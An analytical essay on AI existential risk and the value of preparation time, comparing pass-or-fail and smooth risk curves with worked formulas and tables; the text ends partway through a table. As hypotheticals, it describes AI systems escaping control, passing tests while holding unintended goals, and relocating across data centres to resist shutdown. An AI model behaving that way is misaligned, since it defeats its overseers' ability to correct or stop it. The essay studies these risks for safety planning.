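# Is existential risk from AI concentrated at capability thresholds, or does it change smoothly with preparation time?

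## What is the disagreement about?

Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. It depends partly on how much time people have for safety work before dangerous AI arrives, and researchers model this dependence in two ways. Some treat preparation as a test that humanity passes or fails at some level of AI capability, while others treat the risk as falling steadily as preparation time grows. The choice of model affects how much an extra month or year is worth. That is the practical question behind the 2026 dispute over pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it.

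An extra year of preparation before building an AI system capable of overpowering its makers could affect two hypothetical developers differently. The first developer's safety team needs a method for checking what goals the system has, and none of its other work will help without one. If the team is eight months from finishing the method, the extra year turns failure into success. If it is five years from finishing, or already has the method, the year changes nothing. The second developer has several hundred small flaws in its training and monitoring, any of which might lead to disaster. A year of repairs lowers its chance of catastrophe from 20% to 17%, and another year would lower it a little more.

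### The risk curve and the value of a year

Authors define existential risk slightly differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, count extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, uses a broader definition that covers threats to humanity's long-term potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the examples of a ruined planet whose survivors can never be more than foragers and a global tyranny that nobody can ever escape. The broader definition suits AI better because most writers on preparation time have in mind a takeover, in which AI systems gain control against human wishes. A takeover could leave billions of people alive with no say over their future.

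Preparation time is the calendar time available for safety work before anyone builds or deploys dangerous AI. Much of this work is on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The amount of work done in a year can vary widely. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) expects risk to fall faster as more alignment researchers work on subproblems in parallel, though each may get less done as the field grows.

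A risk curve plots the probability of catastrophe, p, against preparation time, T. The marginal value of time is the reduction in p from one more month or year of preparation. For a year, it is p(T) − p(T + 1). In the examination picture, preparation requires some amount of time R. The curve stays flat at a high level until T reaches R, then drops at once to a low level and stays there. An extra year therefore reduces the risk by the whole drop if R falls within that year, and doesn't reduce it otherwise.

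McAleese uses a simple model in which risk changes smoothly with time. The risk from a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans in practically every field, is 50% if someone builds it in 2022 and falls by one percentage point for each year of delay. This gives p(T) = 0.50 − 0.01T, where T is the number of years after 2022, and implies that alignment takes about fifty years to solve. McAleese acknowledges that both numbers are guesses. The starting figure lies between Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which assumes that humanity makes a serious effort in the meantime, and the 90% or more that McAleese thinks possible with no alignment work.

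McAleese adds that the average rate of progress will be linear even if progress itself is not. This is arithmetically fair, but we can't infer from an average how much any particular year reduces the risk. Suppose the risk stayed at 50% for forty-nine years and fell to zero in the fiftieth. The average reduction would still be one percentage point a year, even though the first forty-nine years had not reduced the risk at all.

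Risk falls as preparation time increases and, for a given amount of preparation, rises with AI capability. "Smooth" means only that every bit of preparation time reduces risk, though some bits may reduce it much more than others. If researchers solve the easy problems early, risk drops quickly and then levels out. If their experiments become more relevant as the available AI systems come to resemble the dangerous ones, later years reduce risk more. McAleese mentions both effects and guesses that, together with the growing number of researchers, they roughly cancel out.

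A smooth curve can also be so steep in one stretch that it is a step for practical purposes. If nearly all of the fall in risk happens within three weeks of preparation time, a developer considering a one-year delay may as well treat it as a step, but a developer considering a two-day delay should not.

### Two claims that come apart

The examination picture combines two claims, one about danger and one about preparation. The first is that danger arrives at a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a danger that was absent or small becomes present or large. The second is that there is a preparation requirement, an amount of safety work that people must finish in time, normally before AI crosses such a threshold, to avoid catastrophe. On this view, finishing only part of that work would not prevent catastrophe.

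Whether danger arrives suddenly and whether safety work reduces risk gradually are separate questions, and any combination of answers is coherent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) combines a sudden arrival of danger with gradual returns to safety work.

| | Preparation either suffices or fails | Every bit of preparation lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Danger arrives at a level of capability | At a certain level an AI system can escape human control, and only a complete alignment method prevents disaster | Bostrom: one launch of superintelligence, with a chance of catastrophe that declines as safety work goes on |
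| Danger grows gradually with capability | AI systems acquire more power year by year, and only a shutdown arrangement without gaps can reverse it | Trammell and Aschenbrenner: each technological advance adds a little danger and each restriction removes a little |

In Bostrom's model, all of the risk from AI falls at the single moment when someone launches superintelligence. He compares choosing when to launch to a patient with severe heart disease deciding when to have a bypass operation. The patient faces the risk of the operation on one day, but a more skilful surgeon next year would still improve the odds of survival by some amount. Bostrom grants that in reality there may be a long series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch. He keeps the single launch because it makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and he expects his points to carry over to messier cases.

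The opposite combination is less familiar. Suppose that AI systems gradually take over the running of companies, armies and ministries, and that the danger grows a little each year without jumping at any level of ability. Suppose also that people could take back control only by shutting down every large data centre in the world at once, because the AI systems could move to any site that stayed on. An arrangement that covered 95% of the sites would then be no better than having no arrangement.

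Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume neither kind of jump. In their main model, the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, equals a constant times A^α · x^β. A is the level of technology, and x is a policy choice between 0 and 1, where a lower x means tighter restrictions and less consumption. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. The hazard rate rises smoothly with A, and restrictions can bring it to zero only if consumption is given up altogether. The model represents preparation time only loosely, because x measures the restrictions in force at a given moment, not a growing stock of safety research.

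AI can also progress smoothly and still cross a capability threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI, illustrate this with nuclear fission in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each generation of neutrons in a mass of uranium produces the next, and adding uranium smoothly raises the ratio of each generation's size to the previous one's from just below one to just above it. A thousand neutrons that multiply by 0.99 per generation have almost all disappeared after a thousand generations. If they multiply by 1.01, the same process produces about 21 million.

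Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI will probably cross thresholds of this sort, but they say their case for expecting catastrophe requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses humans, whether quickly or slowly. They see thresholds as a reason to act soon, since there may be little time left once the danger is obvious.

The claims bear on different decisions. If there is a capability threshold, safety work done after AI crosses it may come too late. If safety requires a minimum amount of preparation, work that falls short of that minimum may achieve little or nothing. Someone who accepts only the first claim should value every week gained before the threshold, while someone who accepts only the second has no particular date to worry about but should see little value in a partial solution.

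### State risk and transition risk

Taking more time to prepare for AI also prolongs exposure to other dangers. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two ways in which risk relates to time. A state risk accumulates for as long as one remains in a condition. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from passing through a change once, however long the passage takes. *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits Bostrom with the distinction but notes some earlier mentions.

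Asteroids pose a state risk because, unless people learn to deflect them, the chance of a large impact by 2030 is higher than by 2029. The creation of superintelligence is the usual example of a transition risk. McAleese argues that the danger would rise sharply around the time of its creation and then stop growing, either because the catastrophe had happened or because an aligned superintelligence could prevent any others.

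With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that a state risk strikes within T years is 1 − e^(−hT), which approaches 1 as T grows. Leaving the risky state sooner therefore lowers that chance. Using illustrative numbers, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and calculate that jumping ahead by ten years of technological growth would raise humanity's chance of long-run survival from about 65% to about 65.7%.

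For transition risk, they consider a case in which each proportional advance in technology carries the same danger however fast it happens. The hazard rate is then a constant c times the growth rate of the technology level A. The total hazard from a level A₀ to a higher level A₁ is c · ln(A₁/A₀), which does not depend on how long the advance takes. A doubling of technology adds 0.69c whether it takes one year or ten.

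So delay reduces a transition risk of this kind only if people use the extra time to make the transition safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow for cases where the pace itself affects the risk. If several new technologies are more dangerous together than one after another, a slower pace is safer even without additional safety work, and if they are less dangerous together, a slower pace is riskier.

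Delaying superintelligence therefore exposes humanity to existing state risks for longer, but it can reduce the transition risk. McAleese compares these effects using Ord's estimate that all natural existential risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a year's delay adds roughly 0.0001 of a percentage point of natural risk, while McAleese expects a year of alignment research to remove one point of risk. Delay also adds risks that are harder to estimate, because it prolongs exposure to nuclear war and leaves humanity to face technologies such as synthetic biology without the help of an aligned superintelligence. On McAleese's figures, a further year's delay increases total risk if it adds more than about one point of risk from all other sources combined. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought in 2014 that the state risks of the world before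 advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk from AI.

Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a different calculation, in which the harm that accumulates during a delay is largely the ordinary deaths of people now alive, about 170,000 a day, which superintelligence might prevent. Those deaths are a serious harm but not an existential risk, so a delay that is too long by Bostrom's calculation could still lower the chance of extinction.

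Some of the danger from AI is a state risk rather than a transition risk. A company that stops short of superintelligence but keeps running AI systems it does not fully trust faces some chance of disaster every month. A pause at that stage prolongs that risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, catastrophe is eventually certain if technology stops permanently at a level where the hazard rate is above zero. The value of an extra year therefore depends on the stage of development at which it comes.

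### What a probability of catastrophe describes

People have to estimate a risk curve using what Ord calls evidential probabilities, which rest on the best available evidence and a good deal of inductive reasoning. They can't measure it the way an engineer measures how often a component fails. Nobody could run another trial after an existential catastrophe, and Ord told Fitch that pinning down a one-per-cent chance might take a thousand trials or more.

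A figure such as 30% can therefore mean different things. The outcome of training may depend on accidents, so that if we could run the same year a hundred times with the same preparation, about thirty of the runs would end in catastrophe. Or the amount of work that alignment requires may be fixed, in which case the developers are already on course to pass or to fail, and the 30% reflects only our uncertainty about which. Experts who don't know where the pass mark lies have to average over the places it might be, so their estimates of risk can fall smoothly with preparation even if the actual risk drops suddenly at the pass mark. A smooth curve of expert opinion is therefore no evidence against the examination picture.

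McAleese's figure of one point a year could reflect ignorance of a fixed pass mark, or risk could actually change smoothly with preparation time. For a developer who has to decide today, the expected value of the coming year is the same on both readings. But if there is a fixed pass mark, research that located it would show whether that year was worth a great deal or nothing. If the change is smooth, there is no pass mark to find, and each year is still worth about one point.

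## What is extra time worth if preparation either suffices or fails?

In the examination picture, safety takes a fixed number of years of preparation, R. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, uses D for the difficulty of a problem, measured in the resources needed to solve it. He was writing about research in general, but D can also stand for R.

Extra time helps only if it raises the preparation time T above the threshold D. People who knew D would therefore ask for a pause just long enough to cover the shortfall, or for no pause at all, rather than a round number such as six months.

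### An unknown requirement

Nobody knows D for AI alignment, so people can only assign probabilities to its possible values. Let F(T) be the probability they give to D being T years or less, which is also their probability that T years of preparation will suffice. The marginal value of time is then the slope of F, the density f(T), which measures how likely D is to lie just beyond the time already available.

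Averaging over the possible values of D smooths out the step. If D is equally likely to be one, two or three years, the chance of success rises by about 33 percentage points at each of those years. Thirty possible values give thirty smaller steps, and a continuous range gives a smooth curve. If falling short of D means certain catastrophe and reaching it means safety, the risk after T years of preparation is 1 − F(T), where F(T) is the probability that D is at most T. If falling short leads to catastrophe only half the time, all the gains below are half as large.

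For most of his calculations Cotton-Barratt uses a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal ratios. D is then as likely to lie between one and two years as between ten and twenty. If x is the lowest possible value and y the highest, then for any T between them:

F(T) = ln(T/x) / ln(y/x)

f(T) = 1 / (T · ln(y/x))

Suppose D lies anywhere from 0.1 to 100 years. One year of preparation succeeds with probability 33% and two years with probability 43%, so the second year adds 10 points. Ten years succeed with probability 67%, and the eleventh year adds only 1.4 points. Every doubling of preparation time adds 10 points, but each doubling takes longer than the last. An extra month adds about 1.2 points for a developer that has one year and about 0.1 points for a developer that has ten.

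The width of the range matters as much as T does. If D must lie between 0.5 and 5 years, the second year adds 30 points. If D could be anything from 0.01 to 1,000 years, the second year adds 6. The EA Forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) uses this formula to criticise a common argument for extra effort, that the world is slightly short of solving a problem and a little more work would solve it. Someone who is sure that D is eighteen months will credit the second year with the full 100 points. The post mentions alignment as a problem that people often describe in this all-or-nothing way. Ignoring the uncertainty can also lead people to undervalue time. Someone who puts D at exactly twenty years will think the second year worthless, when on the wide range it adds 6 points.

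All these gains are calculated from the starting point. If ten years pass without a solution, D must be more than ten, and the probability is redistributed over the remaining possibilities. The chance of success in the eleventh year is then 4.1%, about three times the original 1.4%. Cotton-Barratt's update applies only if people would have recognised success. That condition is hard to meet for alignment, because an AI system could behave well in every test its developers think of and still have goals they did not intend. A team that can't tell whether it has reached D can't make the update and doesn't know when to stop preparing.

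Cotton-Barratt argues that extra work should be judged by what it eventually changes, so a month of it can matter even when, as is often the case, people can see that no solution will arrive that month. A month gained today brings all the later work forward, which can make the difference years afterwards if that work would otherwise have finished slightly too late.

### What justifies the prior?

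The main argument for the log-uniform distribution is that somebody with no idea of a problem's scale has no reason to favour months over decades. Cotton-Barratt argues that, taken to the extreme, this leads to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of success from the next unit of effort is α/z after z units have failed, where α is a constant that has to be estimated. He offers the log-uniform version as a cruder approximation that is easier to work with, because credence spread over several orders of magnitude should form a wide, fairly smooth hump that is nearly flat in the middle. He suggests that somebody who is really ignorant of the scale should give no tenfold range of D more than about 30% of the probability. Using a range from 0.1 to 100 years gives each tenfold band 33%, which assumes slightly more knowledge.

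Mathematics provides some evidence for the log-uniform model, which predicts equal gains from equal proportional increases in effort. Thomas Kwa notes in the EA Forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022) that mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew roughly exponentially. But this pattern across many conjectures is weak evidence about any single problem, especially one as loosely defined as alignment.

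*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, another EA Forum post, questions a closely related assumption, that the promise of different lines of inquiry ranges over many orders of magnitude. Diminishing returns follow easily from this, but by the post's own account it largely "assumes the conclusion". The post also gives an independent reason to expect logarithmic returns. Planning often means searching a tree of options, and each further step multiplies the number of branches. If each step brings a similar gain, the effort needed for the next gain multiplies too.

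Knowing something about a problem's structure can overturn the prior. A commenter on Kwa's post points out that raising total spending on COVID vaccines from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, because nobody could distribute a vaccine to billions of people for that sum. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion did have such a chance. The same could be true of AI. If any adequate safety programme must include eight months of testing, the probability of success starts to rise only after those eight months. Cotton-Barratt also considers the reverse case, in which a slow method is sure to work eventually, so the probability of success jumps once there is enough time to complete it.

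The problem may also have no solution. When a reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* raised this, Cotton-Barratt replied that one should multiply the value of the work by the probability that success is possible. If that probability is 70%, the second year in the example adds 7 points instead of 10. Ten years of work without success should then lower the probability from 70% to 44%.

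D is an amount of work, and the amount done each year changes. Suppose the requirement ranges over a factor of 1,000 as before, but the total amount of safety work ever done doubles every year. Each calendar year then adds the same 10 percentage points to the chance of success, which reaches 100% after ten years. If total work doubles only every ten years, each year adds one point, which is McAleese's figure. So risk can fall in a straight line over time even if there is a hidden pass mark and returns to effort diminish steeply.

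The ignorance prior is a reasonable place to start, but I would not lean on the exact rate at which its gains shrink.

 The smoothness comes from being unsure about D at all, whereas the 1/T decline comes from one particular way of being unsure.

### Several requirements

Safety may require solving more than one problem, such as checking a system's goals and stopping thieves from copying it. If separate teams work on the two problems at the same time, the preparation time needed is however long the slower one takes. If the times needed are also independent, the chance of solving both in time is the product of the two separate chances. If either of two approaches would be enough on its own, the time needed is however long the faster one takes. The chance of success is then 1 − (1 − F)², if the approaches are independent and each has chance F of being ready in time.

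These illustrative calculations give each problem the same range of 0.1 to 100 years:

| | Success after one year | Success after two years | Gain from second year | Gain from eleventh year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement | 33% | 43% | 10 points | 1.4 points |
| Two requirements, both needed | 11% | 19% | 7.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Five requirements, all needed | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
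| Two approaches, either enough | 56% | 68% | 12 points | 0.9 points |

When every requirement must be met, the early years are worth less, because finishing one part does little good while the others remain undone. With five requirements, each year from the second to the eleventh adds between 1.1 and 1.5 points, so hidden pass marks can again produce a nearly straight line. Having alternative approaches does the opposite, concentrating the gains in the first years.

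Independence is a strong assumption. If two necessary problems always turn out equally hard, they are solved at the same time, and the chance after one year goes back up to 33%. If two alternative approaches always turn out equally hard, the second adds nothing, and the chance falls from 56% to 33%. Sharing staff also changes the result, since one team that splits its time equally between two necessary problems has only about a 5% chance of solving both within a year.

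The actual gains can also be smooth, not just the expected gains. In a follow-up post on whole fields of research, Cotton-Barratt considers many separate problems, each with its own benefit. If their difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and no single benefit is much larger than the rest, total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of effort. In one of his examples, researchers work in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. They have solved 16 after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000.

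This is close to the situation of a developer with several hundred small flaws to repair. It depends on each repair removing some danger, whatever happens to the other flaws. If an AI system would search for and exploit any remaining flaw, repairing 81 out of 100 might achieve very little. Cotton-Barratt also warns that nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one part, in which case progress on the other parts is little evidence of how close the solution is.

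### A race between two dates

So far T has been a known number, but nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive or when safety work will be finished. Safety work succeeds if it finishes first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a simple version of this comparison by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which uses levels of capability instead of dates. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or deployed, and its safety range is the level of capability it can handle safely. Its AI is safe if and only if the safety range stays ahead of the frontier.

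If the date when preparation is finished and the date when dangerous AI arrives are independent, the chance of success is the average of F(T) over all possible arrival times T. A short delay raises that chance by about the average of f(T) over the same times, multiplied by the length of the delay. Delay therefore matters most when the two dates have a good chance of falling close together.

As an illustration, suppose people expect dangerous AI in six years and a safety solution in nine, each with a bell-shaped uncertainty whose standard deviation is five years. The solution has a 34% chance of coming first, although the best guesses alone suggest failure. Delaying the AI by one year raises this chance to 39%. If both standard deviations are instead six months, the chance of success is almost zero and a one-year delay adds only about 0.2 percentage points, but the third and fourth years of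 delay add 42 points each. When both dates are known precisely enough, success again depends on a threshold, and most of the benefit of delay comes from the years around it.

When the deadline is uncertain, the possibility of early arrival also accounts for a disproportionate share of the value of extra time. Suppose dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving after two years and an 80% chance of arriving after ten. Under the same log-uniform requirement, a one-year delay raises the chance that preparation suffices by 5.9 percentage points in the early case and 1.4 in the late one. The early case therefore contributes slightly more than half of the expected gain.

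In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) makes the same argument about safety work. He collected rough estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who mostly thought AI was much less likely to arrive within twenty years than in the fifty years after that. But using their median figures, he estimated that extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, because far fewer people would have time to contribute to it. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work later, work aimed at late arrival was instead about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

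A delay helps only if it slows AI development more than it slows safety work. If safety researchers need more capable systems to make progress, delaying those systems may also delay a solution. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a slower pace still helps, because researchers have longer to study the systems at each level of capability and so know more when the next level arrives.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), analyzes a race with a fixed deadline. A regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than twelve months, so that a rival does not catch up. In Gan's numerical scenario, the most capable system would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing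 power, so the work would take about 17 months. Development may last at most 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the safety work alone would take 34 months.

Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan fits it to judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario is most useful for showing how an unknown rate of progress makes D unknown. Danger in Gan's model falls gradually as safety knowledge accumulates, without any jump, but there is still a pass mark, which comes from the regulator's two promises. A policy that Gan shows can keep both promises, and so meet the pass mark, still leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed.

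### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (MIRI, 2017) describes another smooth curve, which has very different implications for early time. Amber, who has invested in a drone company, asks Coral, a computer security expert, for advice that would raise the company's chance of building a secure system from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance of success.

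The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. On a logistic curve, each unit of effort adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, so the probability rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Doubling the odds adds about 1 point to a 1% chance, about 17 points to a 50% chance and about 5 points to a 90% chance. Coral considers a project with a 15% chance to be on the useful part of the curve, where it makes sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. Those increases multiply the odds by about 2.4 and 23. Multiplying the odds by 23 would raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 23 in a million.

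An uncertain pass mark can also produce the curve. If credence about D follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly thicker tails than the normal distribution, F(T) is a logistic curve and every extra year adds the same amount to the log-odds. The most valuable years are then those around the best guess for D, whereas under the log-uniform prior they are the first years. The existence of a requirement alone does not imply either pattern.

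Yudkowsky puts the drone company so far down the curve because of what security requires. Coral says developers can't add robustness afterwards, since every part an attacker can reach, and everything those parts interact with, has to be sound. She expects a secure version of a novel system to take at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer if that is less, and calls this a very optimistic lower bound. Even that much extra time would not save a project whose leader lacks the right habits of thought. If AI developers are in the same position, an extra year on its own is worth almost nothing to them, and changing who is in charge matters more.

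A LessWrong commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* doubted that Coral could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. This objection is serious because even a small chance that Coral is mistaken can account for most of the expected benefit of preparation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she is right and a 10% chance that the project's chance of success is really 15%. Doubling the odds of success then raises the overall chance by about 1.1 percentage points, nearly all of it from the possibility that she is wrong. When Amber proposes to assume that Coral is mistaken, since she can't win otherwise, Coral answers that people who keep making convenient assumptions soon end up planning for an imaginary world. That answers the objection only in part, because giving the hopeful case a 10% weight is different from assuming that it's true.

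The same commenter disputed the claim that every part must be sound, citing Qubes, an operating system that isolates programs in compartments so that security depends mostly on a small trusted core. Another reader replied that isolation only limits the damage, and that Qubes worked because its designers put security first from the start. The example still matters for preparation time, because a better design can reduce the number of requirements that must be met together. The table's 0.4% for five requirements is a forecast for one approach to the problem.

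A different difficulty concerns what a middling probability is made of. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, considers an outcome whose true chance p is unknown. If a unit of effort shifts the log-odds by a small amount α whatever p is, the expected gain is:

α · (p̄ · (1 − p̄) − Var(p))

Here p̄ is the average estimate of p, and Var(p) is the variance of p across the possibilities. If everyone knows that the chance of survival is 50%, doubling the odds adds 17 points. If the 50% is an even mixture of worlds with a 1% chance and worlds with a 99% chance, doubling the odds adds only 0.7 points on average. Forethought focuses on the chance of a very good future given survival, where it estimates that this kind of uncertainty cuts the expected gain by about 60%. It expects a smaller cut for survival itself,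 partly because nuclear near misses suggest that survival was never guaranteed.

Extra time can matter a lot under a pass-or-fail requirement, even though the outcome is then fixed at 0% or 100% for any given amount of preparation. A developer one month short of D has no chance of success, and one more month makes success certain. The value of extra time therefore depends on how likely developers are to be close to the pass mark, which f(T) measures. Applying the formula here would make extra time look nearly worthless, because the formula assumes that effort moves the log-odds equally everywhere, and a strict pass mark breaks that assumption. Forethought cautions that the effect of effort on the log-odds may differ between worlds.

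### What uncertainty does not smooth away

In the first example, the second year of preparation is worth 10 points because it turns failure into success in one case out of ten and changes nothing in the other nine. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* recommends a "moderate fatalism" about such problems, in which people accept that their contribution will probably not be decisive and make it anyway because the stakes justify it. Results are therefore a poor guide to whether a delay was sensible, since a year that made no difference could still have been well worth taking.

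The smooth curve also doesn't show how much developers would gain by finding out D. Suppose a developer has one year and is considering a second. There is a 33% chance that it needs no more time and a 57% chance that two years will still not be enough. If it knew D, it could take the extra year only in the remaining 10% of cases and get the same reduction in risk with, on average, a tenth of the delay. Knowing D might matter more in the 57% of cases. A developer that learned D was five years would have reason to ask for a five-year delay or give up the project, but it couldn't tell from the smooth curve alone that it was in that position.

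D is hard to determine, however, because failure has more than one explanation. In Nicholas Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), a researcher can try any number of approaches, each of which may be sound or flawed. A sound approach leads to a breakthrough sooner if the problem is easy and later if it is hard. When an approach hasn't produced a breakthrough, the researcher can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

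Suppose, for illustration, that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard and that a given approach has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound approach produces breakthroughs at an average rate of two a year if the problem is easy and one every five years if it is hard. After a year without success, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 62%, and the probability that the approach is sound falls from 50% to 32%. For a safety team, a year without a breakthrough is therefore some evidence that D is large, but it could also mean that the team's approach is unsound. Wu shows that the best strategy is to alternate between new approaches and ones abandoned earlier, since an approach that looked flawed may only have needed more time.

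## How long should one wait if risk falls steadily?

If risk falls steadily, every extra month of preparation makes a launch a little safer. The reason to stop preparing is that other things can go wrong in the meantime. Binder set out the simplest model of this trade-off in 2021, and Bostrom and Gan use versions of it.

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a risk r₀ of catastrophe, and that safety work reduces this risk at a constant rate g. After T years the launch risk is r₀ · e^(−gT). A background hazard h runs for as long as people wait. Success requires surviving the wait and then a launch that goes well, which has probability:

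S(T) = e^(−hT) · (1 − r₀ · e^(−gT))

Let r be the launch risk at a given moment. Waiting slightly longer removes launch risk at a rate of g · r a year. It also adds a yearly chance h of a background disaster, which matters only in the share of cases, 1 − r, where a launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as g · r is larger than h · (1 − r). The two are equal at:

r* = h / (g + h)

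The best wait is (1/g) · ln(r₀/r*), the time it takes for the launch risk to fall to r*. If the risk is already below r*, it is best to launch at once. The starting risk affects the length of the wait but doesn't change r*.

With a starting risk of 20% and g = 0.2, safety work removes about 18% of the remaining risk each year. If h is 0.1% a year, the best policy is to wait about 18 years and launch at a risk of 0.5%. If h is 2.5%, the best wait is about 3 years and the launch risk is still 11%.

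The lower hazard is the yearly chance that some other existential catastrophe strikes humanity, and S(T) is then humanity's chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take their figure of 0.1% for this hazard from the economist Nicholas Stern. The higher hazard is the yearly chance of death for a person with about forty years left to live. With that hazard, S(T) is the chance that a particular person now alive lives to see a successful launch.

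When the background hazard h is low, the best wait is not very sensitive to it. If natural risks were the only background danger, Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 per century would make h a thousand times smaller than 0.1% a year, but the wait would grow only from 18 years to 53. The wait is more sensitive to the pace of safety work, g, which nobody has measured. At g = 0.05, the best wait is 46 years if h is 0.1% a year and zero if h is 1%.

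When risk falls by a steady percentage, most of the gain from waiting comes early. The first month of waiting removes 0.33 percentage points of launch risk, while a month ten years later removes less than 0.05. If h reaches 5% a year, for instance because companies keep running dangerous AI systems, even the first month of waiting is no longer worthwhile.

The model also shows how one government's interests can differ from humanity's. A government that sees a 2.5% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and thinks superintelligence would protect it, does best to launch once the risk falls to 11%. Humanity as a whole, with a background hazard of 0.1%, does best to wait until the risk falls to 0.5%. If someone publishes a technique that cuts the launch risk from 15% to 10%, the government will launch when it would otherwise have waited.

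### The same calculation with a pass mark

Suppose instead that the launch risk stays at 20% until people have prepared for D years, then drops to zero. Waiting less than D years adds background risk without reducing the launch risk, and so does any further waiting after D. The only sensible policies are therefore to launch now, which succeeds with probability 80%, or to wait exactly D years, which succeeds with probability e^(−hD).

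Waiting is better only if D is less than 0.223/h, which is about 9 years if h is 2.5% and 223 years if h is 0.1%. If D were 12 years and h were 2.5%, someone counting only their own chances would want to launch immediately, while someone trying to minimise existential risk would want to wait the full 12 years.

The smooth curve and the step also differ in how much a mistake about the date costs. With a hazard of 2.5% and a pass mark at three years, the chances of success are:

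| | Launch now | Wait 2 years | Wait 3 years | Wait 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls smoothly | 80.0% | 82.4% | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| Risk vanishes after 3 years | 80.0% | 76.1% | 92.8% | 90.5% |

On the smooth curve, stopping a year too early or too late loses about 0.2 points. With a step, stopping a year too early loses nearly 17 points and leaves people worse off than if they had never waited, while stopping a year too late loses about 2. A developer who thinks there is a pass mark but is unsure where it is therefore has reason to err on the side of waiting too long, as long as the pass mark is probably close.

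If D is unknown but has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, averaging over it gives exactly the smooth curve r₀ · e^(−gT). This result holds only when the launch date is fixed in advance. If people can tell when preparation is complete, they can launch at that moment. With a hazard of 2.5%, this raises their chance of success from 82.6% for the best fixed date to 88.9%. That gain of 6.3 points is larger than the 2.6 points gained by choosing the best fixed date instead of launching immediately.

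### Counting the years of people now alive

Bostrom asks which launch date would be best for people who already exist, a standpoint that philosophers call person-affecting. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work. In the basic version, he maximises the expected remaining years of life for a person now alive.

He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching now with risk x would lengthen the average life whenever (1 − x) · 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

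When people can also choose the date, the best wait is:

t* = (1/g) · ln( r₀ · (m₀ + g) / (m₀ − m₁) )

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after launch, 1/1,400. If the formula gives zero or less, the best policy is to launch at once. Setting m₁ to zero turns the formula into Binder's rule with h = 2.5%, so the long lives after launch hardly affect the timing. The timing depends mainly on the chance of dying before launch compared with the chance of dying because of it.

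Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best policy is to launch immediately, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the reduction in risk. The best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when safety work removes nearly 8% a year. It falls to 9.4 years at 10%, 3.9 years at 50%, and just under one year at 99%, by which time there is little risk left to remove.

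The formula gives waits of several decades only when the starting risk is extremely high and progress is slow. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, it gives 31.4 years. Bostrom's published table lists 14.3 years for this case, an error that a LessWrong commenter found by recomputing the value.

He then adds further considerations one at a time. These are his results when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year:

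| What counts | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
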